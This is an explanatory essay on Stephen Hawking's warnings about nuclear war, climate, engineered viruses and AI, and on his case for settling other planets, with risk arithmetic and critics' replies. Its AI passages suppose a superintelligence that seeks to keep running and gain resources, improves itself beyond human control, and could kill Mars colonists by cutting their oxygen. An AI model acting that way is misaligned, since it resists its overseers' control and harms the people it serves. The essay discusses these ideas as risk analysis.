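# Stephen Hawking on AI, other threats to human survival, and settling other planets

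## Which threats to humanity did Hawking name, and where did AI stand among them?

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was an English theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge who predicted that black holes give off radiation and wrote the bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. From the late 1990s until his death he also warned, in lectures and interviews, that humanity might destroy itself. These warnings spread around the world because he was famous, though he was not a specialist in nuclear strategy, epidemics, climate or AI.

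Three terms help sort these threats. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, when he was executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the Templeton World Charity Foundation a similar definition, focused on threats that might wipe out humanity. A *global catastrophe* does severe damage worldwide, but humanity may survive it. *Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks.

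### Nuclear war, a hot Earth and a virus

Nuclear war was the first threat Hawking named. In *Science in the Next Millennium*, a White House lecture in March 1998, he gave it as his example of a disaster in which we might "wipe ourselves out completely". He also described a milder outcome in which people survive but sink into barbarism. This is roughly the distinction between an existential risk and a global catastrophe. He called himself an optimist and thought humanity had a good chance of avoiding both.

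Hawking may have added global warming to his list of threats around 2000, but the evidence for that date is thin. It comes from a poster in *Hawking says we are doomed this millenium*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, who recalled in October 2001 that Hawking had worried about warming before he worried about viruses. On a visit to China in June 2006, Hawking said he feared the Earth might end up like Venus, with a temperature of 250 degrees centigrade and sulphuric acid rain, according to Science Space Robots' *Hawking Warns Earth Could Become Like Venus* (2006). He said much the same to the BBC in 2017, after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

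Hawking's warning that Earth could become like Venus is the weakest item on his list. In Science Feedback's *Earth is not at risk of becoming a hothouse like Venus*, the climate scientist Christopher Colose pointed out that Venus is far hotter than 250 degrees and that Earth has almost no way of becoming like it. Another reviewer could not see why a warming climate would put more sulphur into the air. Severe warming can still do enormous harm, but the result would be more like a global catastrophe than the sterile planet Hawking described.

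The virus warning dates from October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Highfield (2001), in *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking*, reported in the *Daily Telegraph* that Hawking expected a "doomsday virus" to wipe out the human race within the millennium unless people settled space. Hawking also compared two of his threats, which he seldom did. Mail & Guardian's *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (2001) quoted him as saying that the September attacks had not threatened human survival in the way nuclear weapons do, but that in the long term he was "more worried about biology". Nuclear weapons need large facilities, while "genetic engineering can be done in a small lab", where somebody could make a lethal virus by accident or on purpose. On this reasoning, a virus could be the greater worry without being deadlier than a nuclear arsenal, because far more people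 could make one and governments would have a harder time watching them. *Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking*, a Space.com report from the same month, cited an expert on doomsday scenarios who called Hawking's forecast "fatalistic and highly unlikely".

After that, Hawking's examples varied with the occasion. In November 2006 he told BBC radio that an asteroid collision or a nuclear war could wipe everyone out (Centauri Dreams, *Hawking*, 2006). In 2010 he added hostile aliens. In February 2015 a visitor to London's Science Museum asked which human failing he would most like to correct, and he chose aggression. He said it may have helped people get food, territory or mates in caveman days, but "now it threatens to destroy us all" (Live Science, *Stephen Hawking Thinks These 3 Things Could Destroy Humanity*). Aggression differs from a virus or an asteroid because it is a motive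 and needs a weapon. Hawking connected the two in 2017, when he told *The Times* that this inherited instinct could "destroy us all by nuclear or biological war" (BGR, *This Was Stephen Hawking's Darkest Warning For Humanity*).

### How AI joined the list

Hawking had already given most of his reasoning about AI in the 1998 lecture, although press coverage in 2014 made it look like a new worry. In the lecture he presented it as a prediction about the next thousand years and hardly as a danger. He said that computers at the time were less complex than the brain of an earthworm. But they followed Moore's Law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that their speed and complexity double every 18 months, and Hawking thought this would probably continue until they were about as complex as a human brain. He argued that if complicated chemical molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated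 circuits can make computers behave intelligently, and that intelligent computers can presumably design better ones. He expected little of this within a hundred years.

Three years later, in September 2001, this had become a warning when he told the German magazine *Focus* that computers might take over. The interview was translated from English into German and back again, and the press garbled it. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, a report for *The Independent*, led with the idea that people should re-engineer their genes to keep up with machines. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published the original English after the website KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for it. He had spoken of "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He called for urgent work on a direct connection between brains and computers, so that machines would add to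 human intelligence rather than oppose it. He thought genetic engineering would be slow. The following month he gave the same answer almost word for word in Highfield (2001), *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. The *Telegraph* ran that interview the day after its story about the virus, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed the answer.

On 2 December 2014, Hawking was presenting a new version of the system he used to speak. Intel had built it with the British firm SwiftKey, and it learned from his writing to suggest his next word. When the BBC asked him about this basic form of AI, he replied that the primitive kinds had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution,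 couldn't compete. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reported the milder view of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

*Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, a *Financial Times* interview from the same day, is the more useful of the two because it covers Hawking's views on AI, other threats and space together. He said AI "could outsmart us all" and could become "a real danger in the not-too-distant future" if it learned to design improvements to itself. He argued that genetic engineering would let people increase the complexity of their DNA and improve the human race, but that each change would take about 18 years to show a benefit, while computers double their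 speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a risk that computers would develop intelligence and take over.

The arithmetic is easy to fill in. Eighteen years hold twelve doublings of 18 months each, so by the time one generation of engineered children had grown up, computers would be about 4,000 times faster. But speed and memory are not intelligence, as Hawking had himself pointed out in 1998, when he said that computers were fast and showed no sign of it. Nor can the doubling go on for ever, which he had also said. What carries the argument is the later step, at which a machine becomes good enough at designing machines to start improving itself. Moore's Law only makes it plausible that computers will get that far. The human side of the race is also drawn too narrowly, because people improve their tools and institutions much faster than their genes. (His brain connections of 2001 would have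 been one such tool. They do not come up in the 2014 interview.)

In the White House lecture, Hawking had placed the danger beyond the next century. He now placed it in the "not-too-distant future", and the *Financial Times* reported that he now also called for colonies on other planets, so that a disaster on Earth would not end humanity.

### Was AI one threat among several?

In that interview, Hawking named nuclear war, catastrophic global warming and genetically engineered viruses as threats to survival. He did not include AI. He added only that the number of threats would probably grow as new technologies brought "new ways things can go wrong".

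One could read this as putting AI under "new technologies", as the next entry in a lengthening list. His statements in 2016 fit that reading. In November he again cited climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the three dangers that Live Science then put to other experts in *How to Avoid Stephen Hawking's Dark Prediction for Humanity*. In January, answering a question about his BBC Reith Lectures, he spoke of science and technology in general as the growing source of danger, according to Raw Story's *Stephen Hawking* (2016).

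Hawking more likely thought of AI as a separate kind of threat and never rewrote the list. He reused prepared passages for years (the one about 18 years and 18 months survived nearly intact from 2001 to 2014), so AI's absence from a stock sentence is weak evidence of what he believed. He also talked about AI differently. Unlike nuclear war, it had a hopeful side, and he told Reddit users in 2015 that human-level AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". In 2017 he told *Wired* that he feared AI might "replace humans altogether" as a new form of life, whereas viruses and warming kill people without taking their place. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking’s most dire predictions for the future of mankind* collected the *Wired* remark after his death.

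Hawking came closest to ranking the threats in a speech in Lisbon in November 2017. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, reported him saying that success in creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know". That puts AI first by what is at stake, but leaves open how likely the worst outcome is. His only real comparison of likelihoods, in 2001, put biology above nuclear weapons and did not include AI. The press often quoted Hawking alongside the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, but Hawking did not go that far in his interviews that December.

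### Competence, not malice

The speed argument covers how machines might overtake people, but not why they would then do people any harm. Hawking gave a reason in his answers on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted that October in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

A teacher of AI had complained that students arrived thinking of the *Terminator* films, and argued that software has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed about the films. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he answered. He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and we would be in trouble if those goals differed from ours. He compared humanity to ants, since someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the valley without bearing the ants any ill will.

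A biologist then asked why an AI should want anything that conflicts with human life. Animals compete for resources because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, but machines have not gone through that process. Hawking accepted that designers can in principle give an AI any goal, but he took from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro the point that most goals share the same useful steps. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will do better if it keeps running and has more resources. A very intelligent AI will therefore probably come to seek both, even without instinct or hatred, and people will need some of the same resources.

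Hawking thought the turning point would come when an AI became better than humans at designing AI. It could then improve itself without human help, which might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. This argument depends less on hardware than the speed argument does and more on something like psychology, because the AI has to pursue goals over time and its makers have to get those goals slightly wrong. Hawking did not think that mistake was inevitable. He said it might take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial, and he wanted the research to start at once.

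### The objection that he was no expert

People who worked in AI were often unimpressed by such warnings. In a 2017 TechCrunch interview, reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees among those who call AI an existential threat, and said of them all that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product.

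In the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (December 2014), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, accused Hawking and Musk of confusing intelligence with autonomy. He compared expecting an AI to act for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He added that the programs of the day could not pass a science test for nine-year-olds.

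Some AI experts shared Hawking's concern. He wrote his first widely read article on the subject, published in *The Independent* in May 2014, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists (insideHPC, *Stephen Hawking*, 2014). The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had given a similar warning in 1967, as a World Economic Forum article (2014) pointed out in response to the BBC interview. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) summarised a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person at some point this century, though they could not tell when.

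That settles only who held the view, so a better reply would address Brooks's and Etzioni's arguments. If AI is hard to build, it will come later, and Hawking had told Reddit users to trust nobody who claimed to know when. Etzioni's calculator comparison works well against the *Terminator* films but poorly against Hawking's anthill example, in which the machine pursues a goal that people gave it.

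Still, I would not dismiss the objection.

Hawking was speaking outside his field when he made the Venus claim, and he was still repeating it eleven years later, including the wrong temperature. On AI, by contrast, the specialists themselves disagreed.

Since then AI has moved a long way in the direction he expected. AI systems have been able to pass Etzioni's school science tests for years. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to the BBC interview by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that computers would never match all human faculties because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. They may lack the first two, but Hawking's argument requires only that a machine perform well. The claim about mathematical insight was a forecast about performance, and it looks wrong now that AI systems prove theorems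 that had defeated mathematicians. Hawking cared most about AI that improves itself without human help. This has happened only in part, since AI systems do much of the work of building their successors but people still direct it. Even so, AI has advanced much faster than he guessed in 1998, when he expected little to happen for a century.

### Hawking's list and the 2026 Doomsday Clock

The same reply to the BBC interview conceded that AI might threaten humanity without becoming cleverer than people, through autonomous weapons that start a war by mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, takes a similar view. Each year its Science and Security Board sets a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, dated 27 January 2026, the Board set the clock closer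 to midnight than ever before.

The Board cited all three of Hawking's usual threats. On nuclear weapons, it pointed to three regional conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers, and to the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. On climate, it cited carbon dioxide at 150 percent of the preindustrial level. It did not mention asteroids, as one would expect, since the clock measures danger from man-made technologies.

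The biological threat has grown since 2001. The Board's most alarming example is "mirror life", synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. If such a cell could copy itself, it might escape the normal checks on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries urged against making one. The concern resembles Hawking's worry about small laboratories, though it involves a bacterium rather than a virus.

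The two lists diverge on AI. The Board worried that AI could help someone design new pathogens, that it spreads disinformation, and that armed forces are building it into their systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* adds that heavy reliance on opaque software could be dangerous in nuclear command even if a human always makes the final decision. In each case AI makes an older threat worse. The Board's list does not include a superintelligence with goals of its own, so its remedy also differs from Hawking's. The Board asked the United States, Russia and China to agree on guidelines for military AI, while Hawking had asked for research into making AI beneficial before anyone switched on a strong AI.

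## Why did Hawking say humanity must settle other planets, and does the argument hold?

Hawking argued for space settlement, meaning people living permanently beyond Earth, as a kind of insurance. Any one planet will suffer a disaster sooner or later, so humanity should not all live on one. He usually put this in a sentence or two. The fullest short version came at his BBC Reith Lectures, which he recorded at London's Royal Institution on 7 January 2016, when someone in the audience asked whether the world would end naturally or man would destroy it first. Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats*, a report in the Cambridge student newspaper, gives his answer. After naming his usual threats, he argued roughly as follows:

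1. The chance of a disaster on Earth in any one year may be quite low, but it adds up, and becomes "a near certainty in the next thousand or 10,000 years".
2. By then people should have spread into space and to other stars, so a disaster on Earth would not end the human race.
3. Self-sustaining colonies, which could survive indefinitely if all supplies from Earth stopped, are at least a hundred years away.
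4. So "we have to be very careful in this period".

He added that people will not stop making progress or reverse it, so they have to recognise the dangers and control them.

### How a small annual risk adds up

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for one year is 1 − *p*, and for *n* years it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

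Hawking never gave a figure for *p*. If "near certainty" means 95%, his claim requires an annual risk of about 0.3%, or one in 330, over 1,000 years, or about 0.03% over 10,000 years.

| Annual risk | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 26% | 45% | 78% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% | 95% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the real danger, but it shows how much depends on whether the figure is a "thousand or 10,000" years. The chance of disaster before the earliest date at which Hawking expected a self-sustaining colony is one in four at the higher risk, but only about one in thirty at the lower risk, in which case humanity could take its time.

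The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Hawking expected new technologies to bring new threats, which would raise the risk, but people may also learn to control existing threats. If the annual risk started at 0.3% and halved every century, the total chance of a disaster would never exceed about 45%. The near certainty therefore depends on the further assumption that people never get the risk down and keep it down. One disaster could also raise or lower the risk of another. A nuclear war, for example, might wreck the institutions that hold back the next disaster, or frighten the survivors into disarming.

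A disaster need not mean extinction. In a radio programme for his 70th birthday, Hawking called a disaster such as nuclear war or global warming "almost certain" within a thousand years, but said extinction was possible and "not inevitable", UPI reported in January 2012. If one disaster in ten killed everybody, the higher annual risk would give a 26% chance of extinction over the thousand years instead of 95%. That is still a terrible risk and enough to justify some insurance, but it is far from showing that humanity is doomed if it stays on Earth.

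Settling other worlds would make human extinction less likely if disasters struck each world independently. If each of two worlds had a 26% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing both in that century would be about 7%. With three worlds it would be under 2%, and the survivors could resettle the empty ones. This is the strongest part of Hawking's reasoning, but it depends entirely on the disasters being independent. A common-cause risk, meaning a danger that could destroy all settlements together, would cancel the benefit. Whether AI is such a danger is a separate question. The benefit would also disappear if a colony could not survive without Earth, because losing Earth would then mean losing both.

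### The plan he gave NASA

In *Why We Should Go Into Space*, an April 2008 lecture at George Washington University for NASA's 50th anniversary, Hawking proposed that the world spend a quarter of a percent of its GDP on space. He suggested aiming for a base on the Moon by 2020, a crewed landing on Mars by 2025, and travel to other stars over the next 200 to 500 years.

Hawking wanted any long-term base to be on a moon or planet because weightlessness weakens the bones. Settlers there could also shelter underground from cosmic rays and find raw materials. The Moon is close and may have ice at its poles. Mars has plenty of polar ice, but gets half of Earth's warmth and has one percent of its air pressure. He ruled out nearly everything else in the solar system. He said about a thousand stars lie within 30 light years, and if one in a hundred has an Earth-sized planet at the right distance for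 liquid water, there are roughly ten candidates.

Hawking's budget figures don't quite fit together. He spoke of raising the international space budget twentyfold, but also of spending a quarter of a percent of world GDP. NASA was then getting 0.12% of American GDP, or about 0.03% of the world's, so twenty times NASA's budget alone would have been more than half a percent. A quarter of a percent would have paid for about nine NASAs. Even so, he was right that either sum is small next to the world economy.

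Neither target date was met. As of December 2026, nobody has built a Moon base or been to Mars, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A White House order of December 2025 set goals of landing Americans on the Moon by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost there by 2030, and China aims to land its own astronauts there by 2030. No country has a firm date for sending people to Mars. In 2016 Elon Musk planned to start settling Mars by 2024, but in February 2026 he said that his company SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first, because one on Mars would take more than twenty years.

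The missed dates do little to weaken the argument, because Hawking meant them as targets to revive public interest, as President Kennedy's Moon target had done in the 1960s. In the same lecture he gave longer estimates of what was possible: a Moon base within 30 years, Mars in 50, and the moons of the outer planets in 200. The earliest of those dates is 2038, so it is too early to judge them. It looks worse that he repeated the same numbers nine years later. At the Starmus science festival in Norway in June 2017, according to GeekWire, he again said 30 years for the Moon and 50 for Mars, which moved both dates back nine years. He also proposed 2020 and 2025 as goals again, although 2020 was less than three years away.

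The longer timetable is a bigger problem for Hawking's argument. In 2006 he told BBC radio that nowhere else in the solar system is like Earth, "so we would have to go to another star", as Centauri Dreams quoted him. If humanity is safe only once it reaches another star, that will take 200 to 500 years, and at the higher annual risk the chance of a disaster in that time is between 45% and 78%. A self-sustaining colony on Mars might be enough protection against some threats. It would survive a virus or a nuclear war on Earth, but a nearby supernova, which Hawking mentioned in 2010, could threaten the whole solar system.

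### A thousand years, a hundred or thirty?

Newspapers reported a series of shrinking deadlines, and it looked as if Hawking were panicking. Most of the shrinking happened in the reporting.

Hawking used the figure of a thousand years for longer than any other. It goes back to the October 2001 *Telegraph* interview about the virus, where he reasoned that too many accidents can befall life on a single planet. In his own text of the *Oxford Union Speech* (2016), he wrote that he did not think we would survive "another thousand years" without escaping Earth. Engadget's *Stephen Hawking warns humans may have only 1,000 years left on Earth* (2016) pointed out that he had used the line word for word in a speech at a Los Angeles hospital in 2013.

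In May 2017, The Independent quoted a BBC statement announcing a documentary. The statement said Hawking believed people must be living on another planet "within 100 years" for the species to survive. The World Economic Forum republished an article remarking that he had cut his forecast by 900 years in six months.

But the BBC wrote that sentence, in the third person, and the University of Manchester's *BBC TWO*, a description of the finished film, repeats it the same way. In the trailer, transcribed in the Open University's *OU BBC STEM Trailer 2017* (2017), Hawking himself says that humans need to leave Earth and make a new home on another planet, and that "to stay risks annihilation". He gives no date. The New Statesman (2017) wrote that he wanted people off the planet within a century, but the remarks it quoted below that statement, from a Royal Society event that month, include no date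 either.

He did say "100 years" in the American version of the film. Tasoff, in *Stephen Hawking Will Explore Humanity's Future*, quotes the line as "In the next 100 years, we will embark on our greatest ever adventure." This predicts when the journey will begin. The Smithsonian Channel (2018), which broadcast this version, gave two different readings in one press release. The first was that humans must colonise space within a hundred years, and the second, a much easier goal, was that they need an escape plan in place by then.

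"Within 100 years" is hard to reconcile with what Hawking had told the Reith audience sixteen months earlier, that a self-sustaining colony would take at least a hundred years. If both claims were true, a colony could not be ready in time, and there would be little point in starting one. A publicist probably presented the time needed to build a colony as the time humanity had left, though Hawking may have said something stronger in a part of the film that nobody quoted, or agreed to the BBC's wording.

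After the Starmus lecture, TimesLIVE's *We've got to get out of here* (2017) also misreported Hawking's timeline for a Moon base. It reported that people must start leaving Earth within 30 years to avoid being wiped out, but 30 years was his estimate for building the base. Reporters also mixed up his speeches. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Stephen Hawking says we have 1,000 years* placed the "near certainty" answer in the Oxford Union speech, but it does not appear in his text of that speech. Live Science's *In a Final TV Appearance, Stephen Hawking Imagines Humanity Colonizing Alien Worlds* gave the Oxford figure as about 100 years.

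Hawking is partly to blame for readers treating a dangerous century as a deadline for leaving Earth, because he talked about both in the same interview. In 2010 he told the website Big Think that avoiding disaster would be "difficult enough" over the coming century, never mind the next thousand or million years. Based on that interview, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking says humanity is doomed unless it takes to the stars* said people might have less than 200 years to find a way off the planet. Hawking was describing a dangerous period to get through, as he did again in 2016.

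### Was he exaggerating the danger?

Benny Peiser, who studied apocalyptic movements at Liverpool John Moores University, told Space.com in 2001 that Hawking's forecast was "regrettable hype". In a letter to the *Telegraph*, he complained that Hawking chose his disasters arbitrarily, having predicted a Venus-like Earth only a year before. He argued that people who forecast doom tend to exaggerate dangers and underrate the chance that somebody finds a remedy. Humans and their ancestors, he noted, had survived ice ages, asteroid impacts and plagues for more than five million years, and he thought technology had made survival over the next thousand years more likely than ever.

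The point about remedies is a good objection to the assumption of constant risk. The historical record is also good evidence, but only about natural risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, used humanity's long survival to estimate that the annual chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. That is at most 7% over a thousand years, so asteroids and volcanoes cannot account for Hawking's near certainty.

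The risk would have to come from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and those five million years of history give no evidence about either. People have had the means to destroy a civilisation for about eighty years. With an annual risk of 0.3%, the chance of getting through eighty years unharmed would be better than three in four, so our survival so far is little evidence against a risk of that size. Peiser's confidence about the next thousand years goes as far beyond the evidence as Hawking's alarm did.

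### Would a colony work as a backup?

Martin Rees, Hawking's colleague at Cambridge, took the dangers as seriously as Hawking did but rejected settling other planets as the remedy. In *On the Future* (2018), he called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems, and said he disagreed with Hawking and Musk. Nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest, and he thought dealing with climate change would be easy compared with making Mars habitable. He expected a few privately funded adventurers to settle on Mars, but he objected to mass emigration and to the hope that it would spare anyone the work of solving Earth's problems.

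Eric Mack, a columnist at *Forbes*, argued similarly in 2017 that even after a series of disasters, Earth would be more hospitable than Mars, and rebuilding would be cheaper than learning to farm on Mars. As a comparison of places to live, this is hard to dispute, since Earth would still have air to breathe and water to drink after a nuclear war. But it doesn't quite answer Hawking's argument, because a backup only needs to have living people in it when everyone on Earth is dead. A sealed, self-supporting shelter on Earth could provide much of the same protection, though. Anyone able to build a closed settlement on Mars could first build one under a mountain at far lower cost, and it would protect its people from most viruses and from the cold and hunger after a nuclear war. Mars does better only against disasters that would also reach the shelter, and against whatever the people outside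 might do to it.

The most detailed doubts are about whether anyone can build such a settlement. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out to write a hopeful book about space settlement, but *A City on Mars* (2023) argues that self-sustaining colonies are much harder to build than their advocates think. Much of the argument is about missing knowledge. Astronauts have lived in orbit for a year or so at a time, but the longest anyone has spent on the Moon is about three days, so nobody knows what decades in weak gravity do to an adult. A self-sustaining colony would also have to raise children, and nobody knows whether a woman can safely carry a child in weak gravity or whether the child would grow up healthy.

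Keeping people alive in a closed ecosystem is another unsolved problem. Starting in 1991, eight people tried to live for two years on what they grew in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. They went hungry, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump in more. A Mars colony would have no breathable air outside to pump in. It would also have to make its own medicines and replacement computer chips, which on Earth takes supply chains involving millions of people. At Starmus, Hawking spoke of taking several thousand people, with animals, plants, fungi, bacteria and insects. That might be enough people to avoid inbreeding, but it is far too few to run a chip industry.

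Hawking had little to say about any of this. Lucy Haken, who produced and directed the 2017 film, told Live Science that he "hadn't really suggested a plan" and wanted other people to take up the question. The Weinersmiths' evidence does not refute him, because he never said that colonies would be easy or soon, but it does bear on how long they would take. If self-sustaining colonies are several centuries away rather than one, people will have to keep Earth safe for that long without a backup, and by then they may be good enough at it to need the backup much less.

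The Weinersmiths also argue that settlement could increase the danger, since it would give countries something new to fight over and spread the means of moving very heavy objects through space. The philosopher Émile P. Torres had already gone much further in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), arguing that settlers on distant worlds would grow apart in culture, politics and eventually biology. No government could keep the peace among them, because messages would take years to arrive. Each civilisation would have terrible weapons and good reason to fear the others, so the likely result would be catastrophic wars and immense suffering. Torres concluded that humanity should put off settling space.

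The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied the next year in the same journal, *Futures*, with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He agreed that people planning for the far future should consider the risk of great suffering, but found this picture of endless war mostly unpersuasive. He thought there was more danger that people would take the sceptics too seriously and delay or lose a flourishing future in space.

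Hawking and Torres disagree about the effect of distance between worlds. Hawking's argument relies on distance to stop a war or a plague on one world from killing people on another. Torres argues that distance also stops anyone from policing the other world. Both effects are real, and nobody can say with any confidence which would be stronger between civilisations that may not exist for thousands of years. The dispute matters less for the first colony, which is the one Hawking was asking governments to pay for, because a few thousand people on Mars who depend on shipments from Earth could not realistically start a war with it.

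### The charge of abandoning Earth

Many people heard "humans need to leave Earth" as permission to give up on it. Hawking expected this objection and answered it in the 2008 lecture. He said he did not deny the importance of fighting climate change, but that the world could afford both that and his space programme. He also said that going into space would solve none of Earth's immediate problems. In 2017 he gave the Starmus audience the same reply and criticised Donald Trump over the Paris agreement.

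That answers the objection about money, but not the worry that a promised escape makes people careless. The best answer to that worry is in an essay Hawking wrote for *The Guardian* in December 2016, after the Brexit vote and Trump's election. CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016) reprinted the central passage. He called this the most dangerous moment in humanity's development, because people now have the technology to destroy their planet and "have not yet developed the ability to escape it". He concluded that they have to work together, and asked elites to learn some humility. He added that humans might have colonies among the stars in a few hundred years, but for now they have only one planet and need to protect it.

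This agrees with the Reith answer from the beginning of that year. If colonies are at least a century off, anyone who wants them has to keep Earth in good order until then, because the people who would build them live here. Hawking's full argument therefore gives no excuse for neglecting Earth, although his slogans, which far more people heard, did.

Hawking never made clear whether he mainly wanted to preserve the species or protect people alive now. A colony of several thousand would preserve the species, but it would not rescue the eight billion people left behind. Those who care mainly about humanity's long future may think settlement is worth a quarter of a percent of GDP even if the odds are poor. For anyone more concerned with people alive now, the money would do more good if spent on vaccines and arms control, which protect everyone on Earth as well as the long future.

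## Would settling other planets protect humanity from AI?

Settling a second planet makes extinction less likely only if disasters don't strike both planets, and a hostile superintelligence might. Elon Musk heard this objection at his rocket factory in 2012, when he told Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. In the *New York Times* version of the story, which Gizmodo quoted, Hassabis added that the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there.

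Distance from Earth would fully protect a colony on Mars from an asteroid that hit Earth. It would work nearly as well against a pandemic, because a voyage of several months acts as a quarantine, and against a nuclear war, because missiles built for use on Earth cannot reach Mars. It would offer less protection against an AI, which could follow the colonists as software sent by radio. A signal from Earth reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. An AI might also be there already, because colonists would need machines to supply their oxygen and an AI would probably run those machines. It could then kill the colonists by turning off the oxygen.

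In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepted that spreading out protects humanity against independent disasters, but pointed out that many dangers are correlated, meaning that if one world suffers them, the others become more likely to. War, disease and tyranny are somewhat correlated. The danger from an AI whose goals conflict with ours is almost completely correlated, and Ord grouped it with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached. He still thought settlement useful, but far from enough. Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among the Stars*, a longer appraisal, similarly concludes that settlement immediately reduces the danger from supervolcanoes but does not affect the danger from rogue AI.

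The objection doesn't apply to every risk from AI. For example, Garrett (2024) warned in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI in weapons systems could set off a nuclear war. A self-sustaining colony would survive that war just as it would survive one with any other cause.

### What a shared danger does to the arithmetic

Suppose each world has a 50% chance of a fatal local disaster in the next thousand years, and nobody resettles a dead world. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a disaster that kills everyone on every world. Humanity survives only if that shared disaster doesn't happen and at least one world avoids a local one, so with *n* worlds the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5^*n*).

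| Worlds | Local disasters only | With a 10% common-cause risk | If each world adds a 2% common-cause risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 | 25% | 32.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 10% | 64% |

With the fixed common risk, the total risk never falls below 10%, however many worlds people settle. The first few colonies still reduce it a great deal. If humanity has two worlds, adding a third lowers the total to 21%, while halving the common risk lowers it only to 29%. Once there are five worlds, halving the common risk helps more, bringing the total down to 8%, compared with 11% from adding a sixth world.

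*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes a harsher argument, which the last column illustrates. It argues that any settled world might create something able to destroy all the others, such as self-replicating machines, so every new settlement adds to the common danger. If each world has a 2% chance of doing so, humanity is safest with five worlds and worse off with fifty than with one. This matters for a civilisation spread among the stars, whose worlds could hardly police one another, but it is a poor reason to refuse a single colony on Mars.

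### The machines in Hawking's lecture

Hawking himself had supplied a premise for the objection in *Life in the Universe*, a lecture on his website that divided evolution into three phases (Hawking, 1996). In the first, which lasted about three and a half billion years, evolution occurred only through natural selection. In the second, covering the last ten thousand years, human DNA barely changed, but the knowledge that people hand down in writing grew enormously, and Hawking counted this as evolution too. He estimated that the useful information in our genes changes by about one bit a year, while new books in English add about a hundred billion bits a year, most of them garbage. In the third phase, "self designed evolution", people will rewrite their own DNA.

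Hawking thought humans could not wait for natural selection to make them cleverer and less aggressive, because they might destroy themselves first. He considered nuclear war the most immediate danger, followed by an engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect. The 1996 date fits the contents, since Hawking mentioned the comet that hit Jupiter in July 1994 as recent news. So he was warning about viruses and the climate years before the interviews that made those warnings famous.

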